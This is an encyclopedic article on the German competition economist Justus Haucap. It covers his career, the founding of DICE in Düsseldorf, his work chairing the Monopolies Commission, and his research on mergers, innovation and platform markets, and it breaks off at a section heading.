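# Justus Haucap: Career, Monopolies Commission and Work on Competition

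## How did Justus Haucap become a competition economist, and what did he build in Düsseldorf?

Justus Haucap (born 24 March 1969 in Quakenbrück, Lower Saxony) is a German economist who works on competition between firms and on the regulation of industries such as telecommunications and energy. Since August 2009 he has directed the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. His best-known public office was on the Monopolies Commission (Monopolkommission), an independent five-member body that advises the German government on competition policy and regulation. He sat on it from 2006 to 2014 and chaired it from July 2008 to July 2012.

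Competition economics is the study of how firms gain and use market power, and of what law and regulation should do about it. A firm has market power when it can keep prices above the level that rivals would normally force on it, or let quality fall, without losing much business. In *Angriff aus dem Nichts*, an article in the business daily Handelsblatt, Storbeck (2009) described the field's central question as how prices form under different market structures and levels of competition.

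Much of the practical work in Germany is done under one statute, the German Competition Act (Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen, GWB), which the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) in Bonn enforces. The Office prosecutes cartels, agreements in which rivals fix prices or divide up customers. It also reviews proposed mergers between large enough firms and can block one that would significantly impede competition. Its third task, acting against abuse of dominance, is the hardest to define. Dominance itself is legal, but the law forbids certain conduct by a dominant firm, such as shutting out rivals. Someone therefore has to judge whether a firm holds its customers because its product is better or because it blocks the alternatives.

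Competition cases involve economists because the statute alone is rarely enough to decide them. Whether a merger of two supermarket chains does harm depends on how many shoppers treat one chain as a substitute for the other, and finding that out requires looking at prices and purchases.

### From tax policy to network industries

Haucap came to competition economics indirectly. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists five years of economics at Saarland University in Saarbrücken (1988 to 1993), with a year at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in the middle, and a diploma thesis on tax harmonisation in the European Community. In May 1993 he went to work for Rudolf Richter, who held the Saarbrücken chair of economic theory, and from October 1994 he worked on Richter's research project "The Market as Organisation".

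Richter's field was new institutional economics, which studies the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep their word. Textbook models of markets usually ignore these transaction costs, but new institutional economists explain contracts, firms and legal rules largely as ways of reducing them. Haucap's doctoral thesis applied this approach to advertising. Buyers often cannot check quality before paying. According to one well-known argument, a seller who has spent heavily on a brand name gives them some security, because a bad reputation would destroy the investment. Richter and the economist Dieter Schmidtchen examined the thesis, and Haucap received his doctorate in December 1997.

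While he was still working on it, he spent eight months of 1996 and 1997 at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley. He was invited by Oliver Williamson, who would share the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 and who had applied the idea of transaction costs to competition law. An exclusive contract between a manufacturer and a supplier is sometimes an attempt to lock out rivals, but a supplier who has to buy machinery that is worthless to any other customer may also want one for protection. Without it, the manufacturer could demand a lower price once the machines are in place, so an authority that forbids the contract may also prevent the investment.

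Haucap moved to Wellington before he received his doctorate. He worked at the New Zealand Treasury from November 1997 to September 1999, first as an analyst and then as a senior analyst for competition and regulation. He had the main responsibility for telecommunications, water, post, radio frequencies and basic questions of competition policy, and shared the work on energy and air transport. Most of these are network industries, where a newcomer often needs access to wires or pipes that it would make no sense to build twice. Banning cartels does little to help such a newcomer, so the state has to decide whether the network's owner must let others use it, and at what price. Haucap later dealt with several of the same sectors at the Monopolies Commission, and he returned to New Zealand for research stays in 2000, 2013 and 2017.

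In October 1999 Haucap became an assistant to Jörn Kruse, professor of economic policy at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Hamburg. He completed his habilitation there in November 2003, a second qualification after the doctorate that was long the usual requirement for a professorship in German-speaking countries. Candidates can submit a second book or a collection of papers, and Haucap submitted eight essays on competition, regulation and institutions.

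Haucap turned down a chair in microeconomics at Marburg in 2003. In October of that year he began standing in as professor of competition theory and policy at Bochum, and he held the chair himself from February 2004 to September 2007. He joined the Monopolies Commission while he was there. In October 2007 he moved to the chair of economic policy at Erlangen-Nuremberg, which he held for less than two years.

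Formally, he was a competition economist from Bochum onwards. His two years in Wellington probably shaped him as much as his thesis did, because he learned about particular industries and advised a government on regulation from the inside, which many academic economists who write on the subject have never done.

### Where DICE came from

Storbeck traced the idea for the institute to the Schwarz and Schwarz-Schütte families rather than to Haucap. The families had sold their drug company, Schwarz Pharma, to a Belgian competitor in 2006 and wanted to give some of the proceeds to the university in Düsseldorf. They first considered medical research and a gift of less than ten million euros, which would not have funded much in such an expensive field. Then they considered the smallest faculty, economics and business. The university put Patrick Schwarz-Schütte in touch with H. Jörg Thieme, an economics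 professor there who had long wanted an institute for competition, and the two men talked for more than a year.

By autumn 2007 the promised sum had reached 25 million euros. It rose again, partly because Schwarz-Schütte visited the drab concrete block where the economists worked and decided to give them a new building too. The family's foundation, the Schwarz-Schütte Förderstiftung, signed the contract on 27 November 2008. Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf (2008) announced support of about 40 million euros, up from 24 million, and described it as the largest single gift in its history of more than 40 years.

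The foundation used part of the 40 million to build the "oeconomicum", which serves the whole faculty and opened on 30 November 2010. The rest goes to DICE in instalments over 25 years and covers the staff and running costs of two professorships out of a planned minimum of four. The university bought the land for the building and took on the upkeep. Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf (2022) states in its faculty brochure that the foundation and the university each provide half of DICE's basic funding.

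To some extent, the donors wanted a particular kind of economics. Storbeck reported that Thieme and Schwarz-Schütte both believed competition had too few advocates in politics and among the public. When the university announced the gift, it gave the new institute the task of studying the beneficial effects of competition in allocating scarce resources, which assumes that competition has such effects. DICE's *Organising Institution* puts it more neutrally, saying the family wanted to reduce a lack of well-founded analysis of competition theory and policy in Germany and Europe. Favoring competition is hardly partisan among competition economists, nearly all of whom think it is good in general and argue about where it fails and what the state should do then. Schwarz-Schütte admitted to Storbeck that, as a businessman in health care, he had himself profited from restraints on competition.

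Storbeck called the institute's location in Düsseldorf largely a matter of chance. The university had two professors of economics and offered a degree in business studies but not in economics. The city did have one advantage for the institute, because its Higher Regional Court hears most appeals by companies against the Federal Cartel Office.

In 2008, the year he took over the Monopolies Commission, Haucap was offered a chair and the founding directorship of DICE, and he started in August 2009. He told Storbeck that he wanted DICE to become the leading centre for competition economics in Germany, train people for senior posts in German and European competition policy, and have some effect on policy itself. Lars-Hendrik Röller, a former chief economist at the European Commission, called the founding extremely important because he saw a wide gap between empirical research on markets and the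 practice of those who decide cases. Röller already knew Haucap, having invited him to his department at the Berlin Social Science Center in 2001. Axel Ockenfels, an economist in Cologne, was more cautious. He said the institute's success would depend on the people the university could appoint, and that with Haucap it had made a good start.

### The people and the growth

Haucap was the first of five new professors the university planned to hire, along with about 20 research staff. Hans-Theo Normann, an experimental economist, arrived from Frankfurt in April 2010. He has people play the part of firms in a laboratory to see, for instance, whether they can keep prices up without talking to each other. Christian Wey, a specialist in mergers and in dealings between manufacturers and retailers, also became a professor at the institute. Haucap knew him well from several research visits to Wey's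 department at the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) in Berlin between 2004 and 2009.

The institute has since outgrown the plan. DICE's *Why Economics in Düsseldorf?*, an undated page for prospective students, puts the staff at 13 professors and 16 postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. More private money helped the institute grow. In 2015 the Schwarz-Schütte foundation agreed to pay for two further professorships, in competition and behavioural economics, and for an extension to the oeconomicum with 90 more workplaces. Ddorf-Aktuell's local news report *Erweiterungsbau des oeconomicums der Heinrich-Heine-Universität eingeweiht* covered the handover of the 1,100-square-metre extension in November 2019. A second donor, the Haubrich Foundation, pays for a junior professorship in economics and law with a focus on the digital economy. Reinhold Kesler accepted the post in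 autumn 2024.

As DICE grew, its research also broadened. DICE's *Research* lists industrial economics and competition policy as the first main area, covering cartels, abusive conduct, mergers, telecommunications, energy, health and media, and applied international and monetary economics as the second. The 2022 faculty brochure includes DICE projects on how children acquire non-cognitive skills and on the social costs of economic decline, both funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of university research, and one on behavioural theory funded by the European Research Council. None of these projects is competition economics in the narrow sense, and not everything the institute produces is Haucap's work or even in his field.

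The doctoral programme best shows the division of labour. It began in 2011 on the Anglo-American model, with taught courses and regular progress checks, replacing the old German arrangement in which a candidate worked largely alone for one professor. In May 2014 the DFG agreed to fund it as a research training group, and in 2018 it extended the funding to October 2023. The DFG supports such groups for at most nine years, so the end of the grant did not reflect a judgement of the group's quality. Normann was the spokesperson throughout and also became dean of the graduate school. In his CV, Normann (2025) lists the grants as approximately 2.5 million euros for 2014 to 2019 and 2.8 million for 2019 to 2023.

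Students took specialised courses from the start and had a mentor early on, then two supervisors and a series of milestones for the thesis. DICE's *Graduate Programme Competition Economics (DFG GRK 1974)* divides the research into three areas: institutions, meaning the design and effects of competition rules; related markets; and consumer behaviour, including how real buyers depart from perfect rationality. DFG's grant record, *Competition Economics*, lists the second area as "New Markets", covering the digital economy and the effects of automation on competition.

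Haucap contributes to the training mainly through supervision. He lists 35 doctoral theses for which he was first examiner between 2007 and the end of 2025, 29 of them from after his move to Düsseldorf. The theses' topics include petrol prices, mobile telephony, electricity markets, academic publishing and online platforms. He hoped graduates would go into the practice of competition policy, and at least some have. Lisa Hamelmann, who wrote on the regulation of online markets and finished in 2018, was at the law firm Hausfeld by 2022 and taught at the faculty on the side.

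According to RePEc's *Contact information of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics*, part of an online index of economics papers, the DICE Discussion Papers had reached number 237 in 2016. They were at number 424 in 2025, an average of about 20 a year. Haucap wrote neither of those two papers, but Wey co-wrote number 424, on emission targets for car fleets. The institute also has a German-language series on policy questions, *Ordnungspolitische Perspektiven*. Haucap wrote number 115, from 2024, with his former doctoral student Ulrich Heimeshoff and Jürgen Coppik. It covers the allocation of mobile radio frequencies, which Haucap had worked on at the Treasury in Wellington about 25 years earlier.

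The largest of the conferences was the annual meeting of the Verein für Socialpolitik, the association of economists in the German-speaking countries, held in Düsseldorf from 4 to 7 September 2013. Its theme was competition policy and regulation, and Haucap managed the local arrangements. DICE also holds a winter school, where Normann has been a regular speaker.

### Dean, editor and prize-winner

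Haucap was dean of the whole faculty, including business studies, from January 2015 to September 2018. The foundation made its second gift in 2015, his first year as dean. In 2017 the Henkel family and two of its foundations endowed a professorship in sustainability management with 2.1 million euros over ten years. Deans usually take part in such negotiations, but the university credits the donors, and the talks over the 2015 gift may well have begun before his term.

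He has also edited several journals, most of them for readers who make or apply policy. Since 2011 he has co-edited *Wirtschaft und Wettbewerb*, a competition law journal. He was lead editor of the *List Forum* from 2013 to 2018, and then of *Perspektiven der Wirtschaftspolitik*, the policy journal of the Verein für Socialpolitik, until 2023. In October 2023 he took over the *Journal of Industry, Competition and Trade*, an English-language research journal.

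Haucap was elected to acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, in 2013 and to the North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts in 2014. Of his prizes, the one economists regard most highly is the 2015 Gustav Stolper Prize, which the Verein für Socialpolitik gives to researchers who have influenced public debate on economic questions. Other awards came from groups that favour markets, as he does, such as Die Familienunternehmer, a lobby for family-owned firms, which honoured him in 2018. He also shared a 2009 Grimme Online Award with the blog Carta's other writers, and in 2025 the faculty's students voted him their most popular professor.

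He remains director of DICE, according to his CV, which has entries up to 2026. The CV also lists the Franz Böhm Lecture at the Walter Eucken Institute in Freiburg. The lecture is named after the lawyer and member of parliament who pressed in the 1950s for a strict ban on cartels in the German Competition Act.

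## What did the Monopolies Commission do while he chaired it?

Haucap was teaching in Bochum when the Federal President appointed him to the Monopolies Commission on 12 September 2006, for a first term of four years. He was 37, and the science news service idw (2006) announced that no younger scholar had joined the Commission. Haucap dates his membership from July 2006. He became chair in 2008.

The Commission dates from 1974, and the German Competition Act sets out its duties. The federal government proposes the five members, the Federal President appoints them, and they elect one of themselves as chair. They may not sit in a government or parliament, or represent a business association or trade union. The Commission needs the agreement of three members to adopt anything, and members in the minority can publish their dissent in the report. The chair speaks for the Commission in public but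 has one vote, the same as the other members.

The Commission writes reports but cannot block a merger, fine a cartel or set a price. The Act requires a main report every two years on how concentrated German business has become and how the authorities have applied merger law, and the Commission adds subjects of its own. In the 16th main report, for example, the Monopolkommission (2006) urged the government to allow more competition in services. The government must pass each main report to parliament and reply to it. Before replying to the 25th, the federal government (Bundesregierung) collected the views of the business associations and trade unions concerned.

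Special reports deal with a single sector, merger or law. The laws on energy, telecommunications, post and railways each require regular ones, and the Commission can write others on its own initiative. The Commission also advises on mergers that the Federal Cartel Office has prohibited. The companies can ask the economics minister to allow such a merger on the ground that it benefits the economy as a whole or serves an overriding public interest. The minister must obtain the Commission's opinion before deciding but does not have to follow it.

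Under Haucap the Commission produced two main reports, the 18th in 2010 and the 19th in 2012, and ten special reports, numbered 54 to 63. Eight of the special reports were the regular sector reports, and the other two were about the Competition Act. None of the ten concerned a ministerial authorisation.

### The plan to break up companies

In October 2009 a new coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats agreed to create a last-resort power to break up companies that had done nothing unlawful. Merger control cannot undo an existing dominant position, and the rules on abuse only cover conduct, so a market can stay dominated by a few firms for decades without anyone breaking the law. Parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) gave this as the main justification for the power in its briefing *Kartellrechtliche Zerschlagungen/Entflechtungen in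 den Mitgliedstaaten der OECD* (2016).

Germans had argued about break-ups since the Act was first drafted. The Commission wrote its first long chapter on them in the early 1980s, and the federal government replied that the existing instruments were enough, including the merger control it had strengthened in 1980.

On 8 January 2010, the economics ministry presented a draft provision for breaking up dominant companies. *Kartellrecht* (2010), a newsletter from the law firm Luther, lists the conditions for a break-up, all of which had to be met. One or more companies had to dominate a market important to the whole economy, and the restriction of competition had to be likely to last. Competition also had to be technically and economically possible, which excluded natural monopolies such as electricity transmission grids. The Cartel Office needed a recent, thorough study of the market and an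 opinion from the Monopolies Commission, and it had to expect a substantial improvement from the break-up. According to *Germany Proposes Break-Up Provision for Dominant Companies*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the draft also protected assets that had passed merger control in the previous five years. A company could appeal in court or ask the ministry for an exemption.

Everyone assumed the plan was aimed at the big energy companies. With the grids excluded, that probably meant their power stations. Luther described the reaction of the business press and most competition lawyers as ranging from critical to dismissive. Even the Cartel Office, which would have gained the power, had doubts and saw no case for using it in the foreseeable future. The law professor Wernhard Möschel called the plan stage thunder and said the government was pursuing it precisely because it would neither help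 nor harm anyone.

The Commission gave its view in April 2010 in special report 58, the 60-page *Gestaltungsoptionen und Leistungsgrenzen einer kartellrechtlichen Unternehmensentflechtung* (Monopolkommission, 2010). The title refers both to ways of designing such a power and to the limits of what it can achieve. In the report, the Commission also supported another part of the ministry's draft, a formal right for the Cartel Office to comment on bills that affect competition.

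Haucap gave his own opinion that October, when the Cartel Office invited professors and judges to Bonn to discuss the draft. According to the Bundeskartellamt (2010), he argued that a break-up power would fit well into German competition policy, at least from an economic point of view, because it is so closely related to merger control. If the state may block a merger that creates a dominant firm, it is hard to see why it should never be able to break up an equally dominant firm that formed before the law existed or grew in some other way. He conceded that the power might discourage investment, since a company that expects to lose its power stations has less reason to build them, but he thought adequate compensation rules could solve this problem.

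Other speakers in Bonn gave examples from abroad. Peter Freeman, who chaired the British Competition Commission, described the case of BAA, whose airports had handled about 60 per cent of Britain's air passengers. His authority had ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of two Scottish airports, without finding that the company had broken any rule. An official from the European Commission spoke about the energy companies E.ON, RWE and ENI, which had given up networks or generating capacity. The energy cases are weaker evidence for the German plan, because the companies had offered the sales themselves to settle suspicions of abuse. In an older, discouraging British case, the government made the large brewers give up some of their pubs in 1989, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages noted that the hoped-for fall in prices hardly occurred.

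Nettesheim and Thomas (2011) objected on principle. They argued in *Entflechtung im deutschen Kartellrecht* that the state must not treat companies as objects of market design, because officials rather than competition would then decide how large a firm may be. Haucap's point about compensation addresses the worry about investment but not this objection, because paying an owner the full value of a power station doesn't show that the authority knows how many owners the market needs.

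The government kept the plan in its annual economic report of January 2011. The ministry's draft of the eighth amendment to the Competition Act, published that November, left out both the break-up power and the Cartel Office's right to comment. The amendment that became law in June 2013 lets the Office order structural remedies, including the sale of parts of a company, only against a proven infringement. Wilhelmi (2013), in *Strukturelle Abhilfemaßnahmen bis hin zur Entflechtung von Unternehmen*, also considered whether the old wording had already permitted such orders, which the new wording expressly allows. The remedy must be proportionate to the infringement, which is usually hard to prove.

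The idea came back ten years later. *The 11th Amendment to the Act and Germany´s new competition tool* (Wagner-von Papp, 2023) described a government bill that would let the Office order remedies up to and including a sale after a sector inquiry, even if no one had broken the law. Parliament passed the amendment that year.

### The eighth amendment

The Commission examined the rest of the ministry's draft in its special report 63, *Die 8. GWB-Novelle aus wettbewerbspolitischer Sicht* (2012). Haucap signed the report in February 2012 with Dagmar Kollmann, Thomas Nöcker, Angelika Westerwelle and Daniel Zimmer, and it records no dissent from the recommendations.

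The main change concerned the test for prohibiting a merger. Under the old law, the Cartel Office had to show that a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position. That test can miss harmful mergers, such as one between the second and third largest firms in a market. The merged firm may still be smaller than the leader and so not dominant, but customers lose a close alternative and prices can rise. EU law already used a broader test, whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition, with dominance as the leading example. The Commission supported adopting the EU test because it would cover all harmful mergers and make it easier to use new economic findings.

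The Commission did not want German merger control to copy the EU's in every respect. It advised against an explicit efficiency defence, which lets companies argue that a merger's cost savings outweigh the harm to competition. German law already took some of these gains into account, and the Commission thought that examining the rest case by case would take a lot of work and achieve little. It also wanted to keep the minister's power to override a merger ban. It argued that weighing competition against jobs or other public aims is a political decision, so someone with a political mandate should be accountable for it. If the minister decides openly in a second step, the Cartel Office is under less pressure to let those aims covertly influence its own decision in the first.

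Parliament adopted the European test and kept the ministerial authorisation, as the Commission had wanted. It also raised the market share at which the law presumes a single firm to be dominant from a third to 40 per cent, which the Commission had called acceptable. All three proposals were in the ministry's draft before the Commission commented on them, so the agreement is little evidence of the Commission's influence.

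The Commission had less success when it recommended letting a special rule on energy prices lapse, and parliament extended the rule. Since the end of 2007 it had made it easier to act against excessive prices, and the ministry wanted to keep it for another five years. The Commission found that the Cartel Office used the rule mostly against suppliers to final customers, because their prices were the easiest to check, although competition had often developed best at that stage. Holding prices down there gave customers less reason to switch and new suppliers less reason to enter, and it did nothing about problems further up the supply chain.

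A ban on selling food below cost, even occasionally, was due to expire as well. The ministry and the Commission agreed that it should. The Commission considered below-cost offers mainly a form of marketing that gives shoppers low prices, and it doubted that the ban protected small shops, since the large chains buy more cheaply anyway. Parliament kept this rule too.

For drinking water, by contrast, the Commission wanted more regulation. Households cannot change their water supplier, and local monopolies can charge very different prices. In February 2010 the Federal Court of Justice upheld an order for the supplier in Wetzlar to cut its prices by 30 per cent, after the Hessian competition authority had compared it with 18 others and found its prices up to 58.9 per cent higher. In the 18th main report the Commission called for a proper water regulator, but the Bundesregierung (2010) rejected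 the idea. The Commission repeated the proposal in 2012 and added that competition law should cover what people pay for water whether the town calls it a price or a public fee, because otherwise whether anyone could check the amount would depend on the legal form. The 2013 law instead exempted public fees from the rules on abuse.

The Commission also wanted general competition law to apply to the statutory health insurers. In February 2010, the Cartel Office had opened proceedings against nine insurers that had jointly announced extra contributions. Parliament agreed only in part, extending merger control to voluntary mergers between statutory insurers.

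Soon after he became chairman, Haucap wrote in the journal MedienWirtschaft that the Cartel Office should define newspaper advertising markets more broadly, because papers now competed with the internet for advertisers. If online advertising counts as part of the market, two merging publishers have a smaller share of it and a better chance of approval. The Commission had made the same point in 2004, before he joined. Andreas Mundt, the new president of the Cartel Office, had just said that competition law was flexible enough for a changing media world when MedienWirtschaft put this point to him. In special report 63, the Commission accepted a change that would exempt many small press mergers from review, provided that takeovers in local markets were still reviewed.

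### Telecommunications, post, energy and railways

The sector reports had the narrower purpose of establishing whether former state monopolies now faced real competition and whether the regulator was helping.

In 2009 the Commission reached a largely favourable verdict on competition in telecommunications. The Bundesregierung (2010) agreed and cited supporting figures. Deutsche Telekom's competitors had 8.7 per cent of subscriber lines in 2005 and 32.7 per cent in 2009. Their share of the sector's turnover rose from 49 to about 54 per cent between 2005 and 2008, while total turnover fell from around 67 to 60 billion euros, although people were making more calls and using the internet more. The one weak spot was DSL, broadband over the telephone line, where the competitors' share slipped from 51.4 per cent in 2007 to 48.8 per cent in mid-2009 as cable companies won customers.

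By then the regulator had released nearly all retail telephone markets from special rules. Both the Commission and the government wanted to keep regulating the wholesale level, where competitors rent access to Telekom's network. They disagreed about the EU's revision of its rules, which was meant to encourage investment in new fibre networks. The Commission objected to making regulation friendlier to investors and to further EU harmonisation. The government shared some of the concern about harmonisation but was content with the new rules overall.

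Deutsche Post lost the last of its legal monopoly at the beginning of 2008, but its share of the letter market rose slightly that year. About 700 licensed competitors had around 11 per cent between them. The Commission blamed the weak competition on several rules, including a minimum wage for letter carriers that took effect on the day the market opened and a VAT exemption that only Deutsche Post enjoyed. The Federal Administrative Court found the minimum wage regulation unlawful in January 2010 because the ministry had not heard the parties properly. Parliament opened the VAT exemption to competitors from July that year.

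The Commission's most detailed criticism was of stamp prices. The regulator let the average price of ordinary letters rise each year by inflation minus 1.8 percentage points, the productivity gain it expected. With inflation at 2 per cent, prices could go up by 0.2 per cent. The Commission thought the starting price level was too high and pointed out that Deutsche Post had not used all the increases it was allowed in 2008 and 2009. It also considered 1.8 points too low for a company that was cutting delivery rounds, paying new staff less and sorting more letters by machine. The German government replied that such a formula needs some stability, but it expected the regulator to take the criticism into account. It also accepted that Deutsche Post's discounts for bulk mailers could be used to drive out competitors, and promised new rules.

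Two years later little had changed. CEP-Research's *German watchdogs criticise lack of competition on the domestic postal market* reported the Commission's finding that competitors had just over 10 per cent of the market and that competition was stagnating. When Haucap was appointed, idw mentioned that he had advised both Deutsche Telekom and Deutsche Post, but the Commission's postal reports are unlikely to have pleased Deutsche Post.

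The Commission disagreed with the federal states over electricity and gas regulation. Several states have their own regulators for smaller networks, and the Commission feared that this made the rules inconsistent. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, defended their own authorities. It answered that the differences concerned minor points, that the Federal Court of Justice ensured uniform application, and that the constitution normally leaves it to the states to carry out federal laws.

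The Monopolkommission's next energy report, *Energie 2011*, came out in September 2011, after the government had decided to give up nuclear power. The Commission warned of the consequences for grid stability and prices but also saw an opportunity, because less concentrated generation could attract new suppliers. The government agreed that investors needed reliable conditions. The nuclear phase-out also meant that the companies targeted by the earlier break-up plan would lose part of their generating capacity without an order from the Cartel Office.

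Haucap was blunter under his own name. In April 2011, he and his Düsseldorf colleague Michael Coenen published a paper on the EU's energy strategy, *Mehr Plan- als Marktwirtschaft in der energiepolitischen Strategie 2020 der Europäischen Kommission*. In the title, they called the strategy more planned economy than market economy.

In its two railway reports, from 2009 and 2011, the Commission called for separating the tracks from Deutsche Bahn's train services so that the company would no longer control the network its competitors depend on, but Germany has not done so.

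Zimmer succeeded Haucap as chairman in 2012. Haucap stayed on as an ordinary member until June 2014.

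## What has his research found, and how did it reach the law on digital platforms?

Haucap's own research ranges from the right to keep a mobile number when changing operator to home advantage in football matches without spectators, and he has written most of it with others. The Monopolies Commission's reports are a poor guide to it, because the Commission adopted them jointly. Haucap puts his h-index on Google Scholar at 48, meaning that 48 of his publications have at least 48 citations each. He also joined the economist Ingo Schmidt as co-author of *Wettbewerbspolitik und Kartellrecht*, a German textbook on competition policy and cartel law.

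Several of Haucap's papers are about how wage bargaining and mergers affect innovation. Both can change how much of the return on research a company expects to keep, and therefore whether it pays for the research.

### Who gets the gain from a better process?

When a firm finds a cheaper way to produce and its profits rise, a strong union can demand higher wages. A firm that expects this has less reason to invest in finding cheaper methods. Haucap and Wey (2004), in *Unionisation Structures and Innovation Incentives*, compared how three bargaining systems affect this incentive. Under "decentralisation", each firm's wage is settled independently. Under "coordination", one union for the whole industry sets a separate wage for each firm. Under "centralisation", the industry union sets one wage for all firms.

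The incentive to invest is strongest under centralisation and weakest under coordination, with decentralisation in between, so it does not rise or fall steadily from the first system to the last. The intuition is that a union able to set a separate wage for each firm can demand a higher wage from the successful innovator. If it has to set a single wage, it cannot do that without also raising costs at the innovator's weaker rivals, where jobs may be at risk.

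Haucap and Wey concluded that governments could encourage innovation either by decentralising wage bargaining or by adopting non-discrimination rules, which would stop a union from singling out the more productive firm. The second option suggests that industry-wide wage agreements are not always bad for investment.

The ranking comes from a theoretical model, which the two economists did not test on actual firms. The ranking also depends on how the firms compete. *Price Competition and the Effects of Labour Unions on Innovation* (Basak, 2021) found that unions may even strengthen the incentive to innovate when firms compete in prices and workers' reservation wage, the lowest they would accept, is high.

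### What happened to drug research after mergers

In theory, a merger could either reduce or increase research. Suppose two companies sell similar drugs for the same disease. If one develops a better drug, much of the new revenue comes from the other's patients. After a merger, the company would be taking those sales from itself, so the research is worth less to it. But the merged company may sell more than either did alone, and would then earn the extra margin from an improvement on more sales. It may also combine knowledge that the two had kept separate.

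Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) modelled these effects in *How mergers affect innovation* and tested the model on mergers between drug companies in Europe. The model predicts that innovation is more likely to fall where research costs are high relative to returns and where the products are close substitutes, which fairly describes much of the drug industry.

For the test, the researchers identified the merging companies' competitors from the European Commission's published merger decisions, which define the markets affected. According to Haucap's *Merger Effects on Innovation* (2017), a 2016 version of the study covered 65 cases.

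The three economists also needed a comparison group, since nobody can observe what a merged company would have done without the merger. Using propensity score matching, they estimated from each company's characteristics how likely it was to be involved in a merger, then paired each company that was involved with one that was about as likely to be but was not. They compared how patenting changed from before the merger to after it in both groups. Comparing changes removes the difference between two companies if one always patents more than the other.

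Within four years of a merger, patenting fell by more than 40 per cent at the merged companies and 25 per cent at their rivals, according to Haucap and Stiebale's later summary of the results in *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (2023). Most of the decline was in technology fields where both companies had held patents before merging.

The fall at the rivals is more surprising, because they could have used the merger to get ahead. In the model, they invest more if the merger brings them enough new customers. But if the company that disappears was a weak competitor, they gain few customers and face less pressure from the merged firm's research, so they have less reason to invest.

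### Did the mergers cause the decline?

Matching can only account for what researchers can measure. A drug company may look healthy in the data but merge because its managers know that its research is yielding less. Its patenting would then have fallen even without the merger. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007), in *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, thought that mergers might be a response to trouble. After controlling for how likely a firm was to merge, they found that research spending changed about as much at large merged firms as at similar firms that had not merged.

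Trouble at one company does not explain why its rivals also patented less. A shortage of new ideas across a whole field of medicine would explain both declines, since it could lead to mergers and to fewer patents at every company in the field. The decline was concentrated in fields where the merging companies' research overlapped, which fits the view that mergers reduce competition in research. But a merged company would also close duplicate projects in those fields, which does not necessarily harm patients.

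Patents are also an imperfect measure, because they record early discoveries, most of which never become a drug. Cattivelli, Cojoc and colleagues at Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, made this point in a 2024 literature review, *The impact of pharmaceutical M&A on innovation*. They concluded that the overall effect of drug mergers remains an open question. They also pointed out that, in the 2019 results, innovation could rise after a merger in fields that had little of it before, both at the merged company and at its competitors.

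The study covered mergers between large companies, so it shows little about large companies buying small biotechnology firms, which can have quite different effects. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (Al-Chanati, 2025), from the same consultancy, found that a small firm's drug was more likely to reach the market if a large company bought the firm than if another small one did.

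Other results on large mergers partly support Haucap. The economist Carmine Ornaghi studied 27 of them from 1988 to 2004 and, according to Haucap and Stiebale's summary, estimated that patenting fell by more than 25 per cent and research spending by about 6 per cent. Unlike the 2019 study, Ornaghi's found smaller declines where the companies' products overlapped a lot. In the hard disk industry, four other economists found more innovation after the number of producers fell from five to three. Overall, the evidence gives good reason to be suspicious of large mergers in research-heavy industries, but the figure of 40 per cent is not a forecast for future mergers.

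### From no presumption to a presumption

Haucap's view of how this evidence should shape merger law has become stricter. In 2017, when a first version of the drug study was out, he called a general presumption that mergers reduce innovation "clearly not warranted". He thought a merger from three firms to two was more worrying than one from five to four, but that the theory was too ambiguous for a rule.

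He also thought the European Commission's procedure was biased against merging companies. They had to show that any benefits would arrive within two to four years, while the Commission could object to harm in the distant future. He cited a count by the economist Reinhilde Veugelers, which covered 42 in-depth merger reviews between 2004 and 2016. Companies mentioned innovation as a benefit in four of them, and the Commission fully accepted the argument in one, where it did not affect the decision.

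In a 2023 paper commissioned by the European Commission, Haucap and Stiebale thought merger policy had probably been too lenient. They recommended a rebuttable presumption that mergers between competitors in concentrated markets harm innovation, which would require the companies to show otherwise. Haucap had not suggested shifting the burden of proof in 2017, but this presumption is narrower than the general one he had rejected, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The two economists stated that the views in the paper were their own.

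They also advised authorities to look at competition between laboratories as well as between products, which the Commission had already begun to do. In 2018 it used patent data to identify where Bayer and Monsanto were strong in research, and it approved the takeover on condition that Bayer sold assets including its worldwide seed research organisation.

Research also matters when a company buys a rival that has nothing to sell yet. In a "killer acquisition", the buyer closes down the rival's project to protect its own product. Cattivelli and colleagues cited an estimate by Colleen Cunningham and co-authors that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the drug acquisitions Cunningham's team studied were killer acquisitions. Large internet companies are also suspected of this when they buy start-ups.

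### Why one platform can take the whole market

Many online platforms become more useful as more people join. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, Haucap distinguished two forms of this effect. With direct network effects, users benefit from other users of the same kind, as on WhatsApp or Facebook. With indirect network effects, one group benefits from the size of another, as buyers and sellers do on eBay. His other examples included hotel booking sites and ride services such as Uber, on which he had published a study in 2015.

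These effects can cause tipping, a shift of the whole market towards one platform. Suppose marketplace A has 600 sellers and marketplace B has 400, and each seller uses only one of them. If each seller on a marketplace is worth one cent to a buyer, A is worth 6 euros to the buyer and B is worth 4. Even a buyer who would pay 1 euro for B's better design will choose A. As buyers leave B, 100 of its sellers follow them to A. A is now worth 7 euros and B 3, so the gap has doubled even though A itself has not improved.

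Multi-homing, the use of several platforms at once, can stop this. If, at the start of the example, 500 of A's sellers also offer their goods on B and 300 of B's sellers also offer theirs on A, each marketplace has 900 sellers and is worth 9 euros. The buyer who likes B's design will then choose B. But if A forbids its sellers to use B, B loses those 500 and has at most 400 left. A could win the market this way without offering anybody a better service.

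Physical markets have natural limits that online ones mostly lack. A street market runs out of space, and few customers will travel two hours to reach it, while a website can add sellers at little cost and is equally close to every customer.

### Google, Amazon and Facebook

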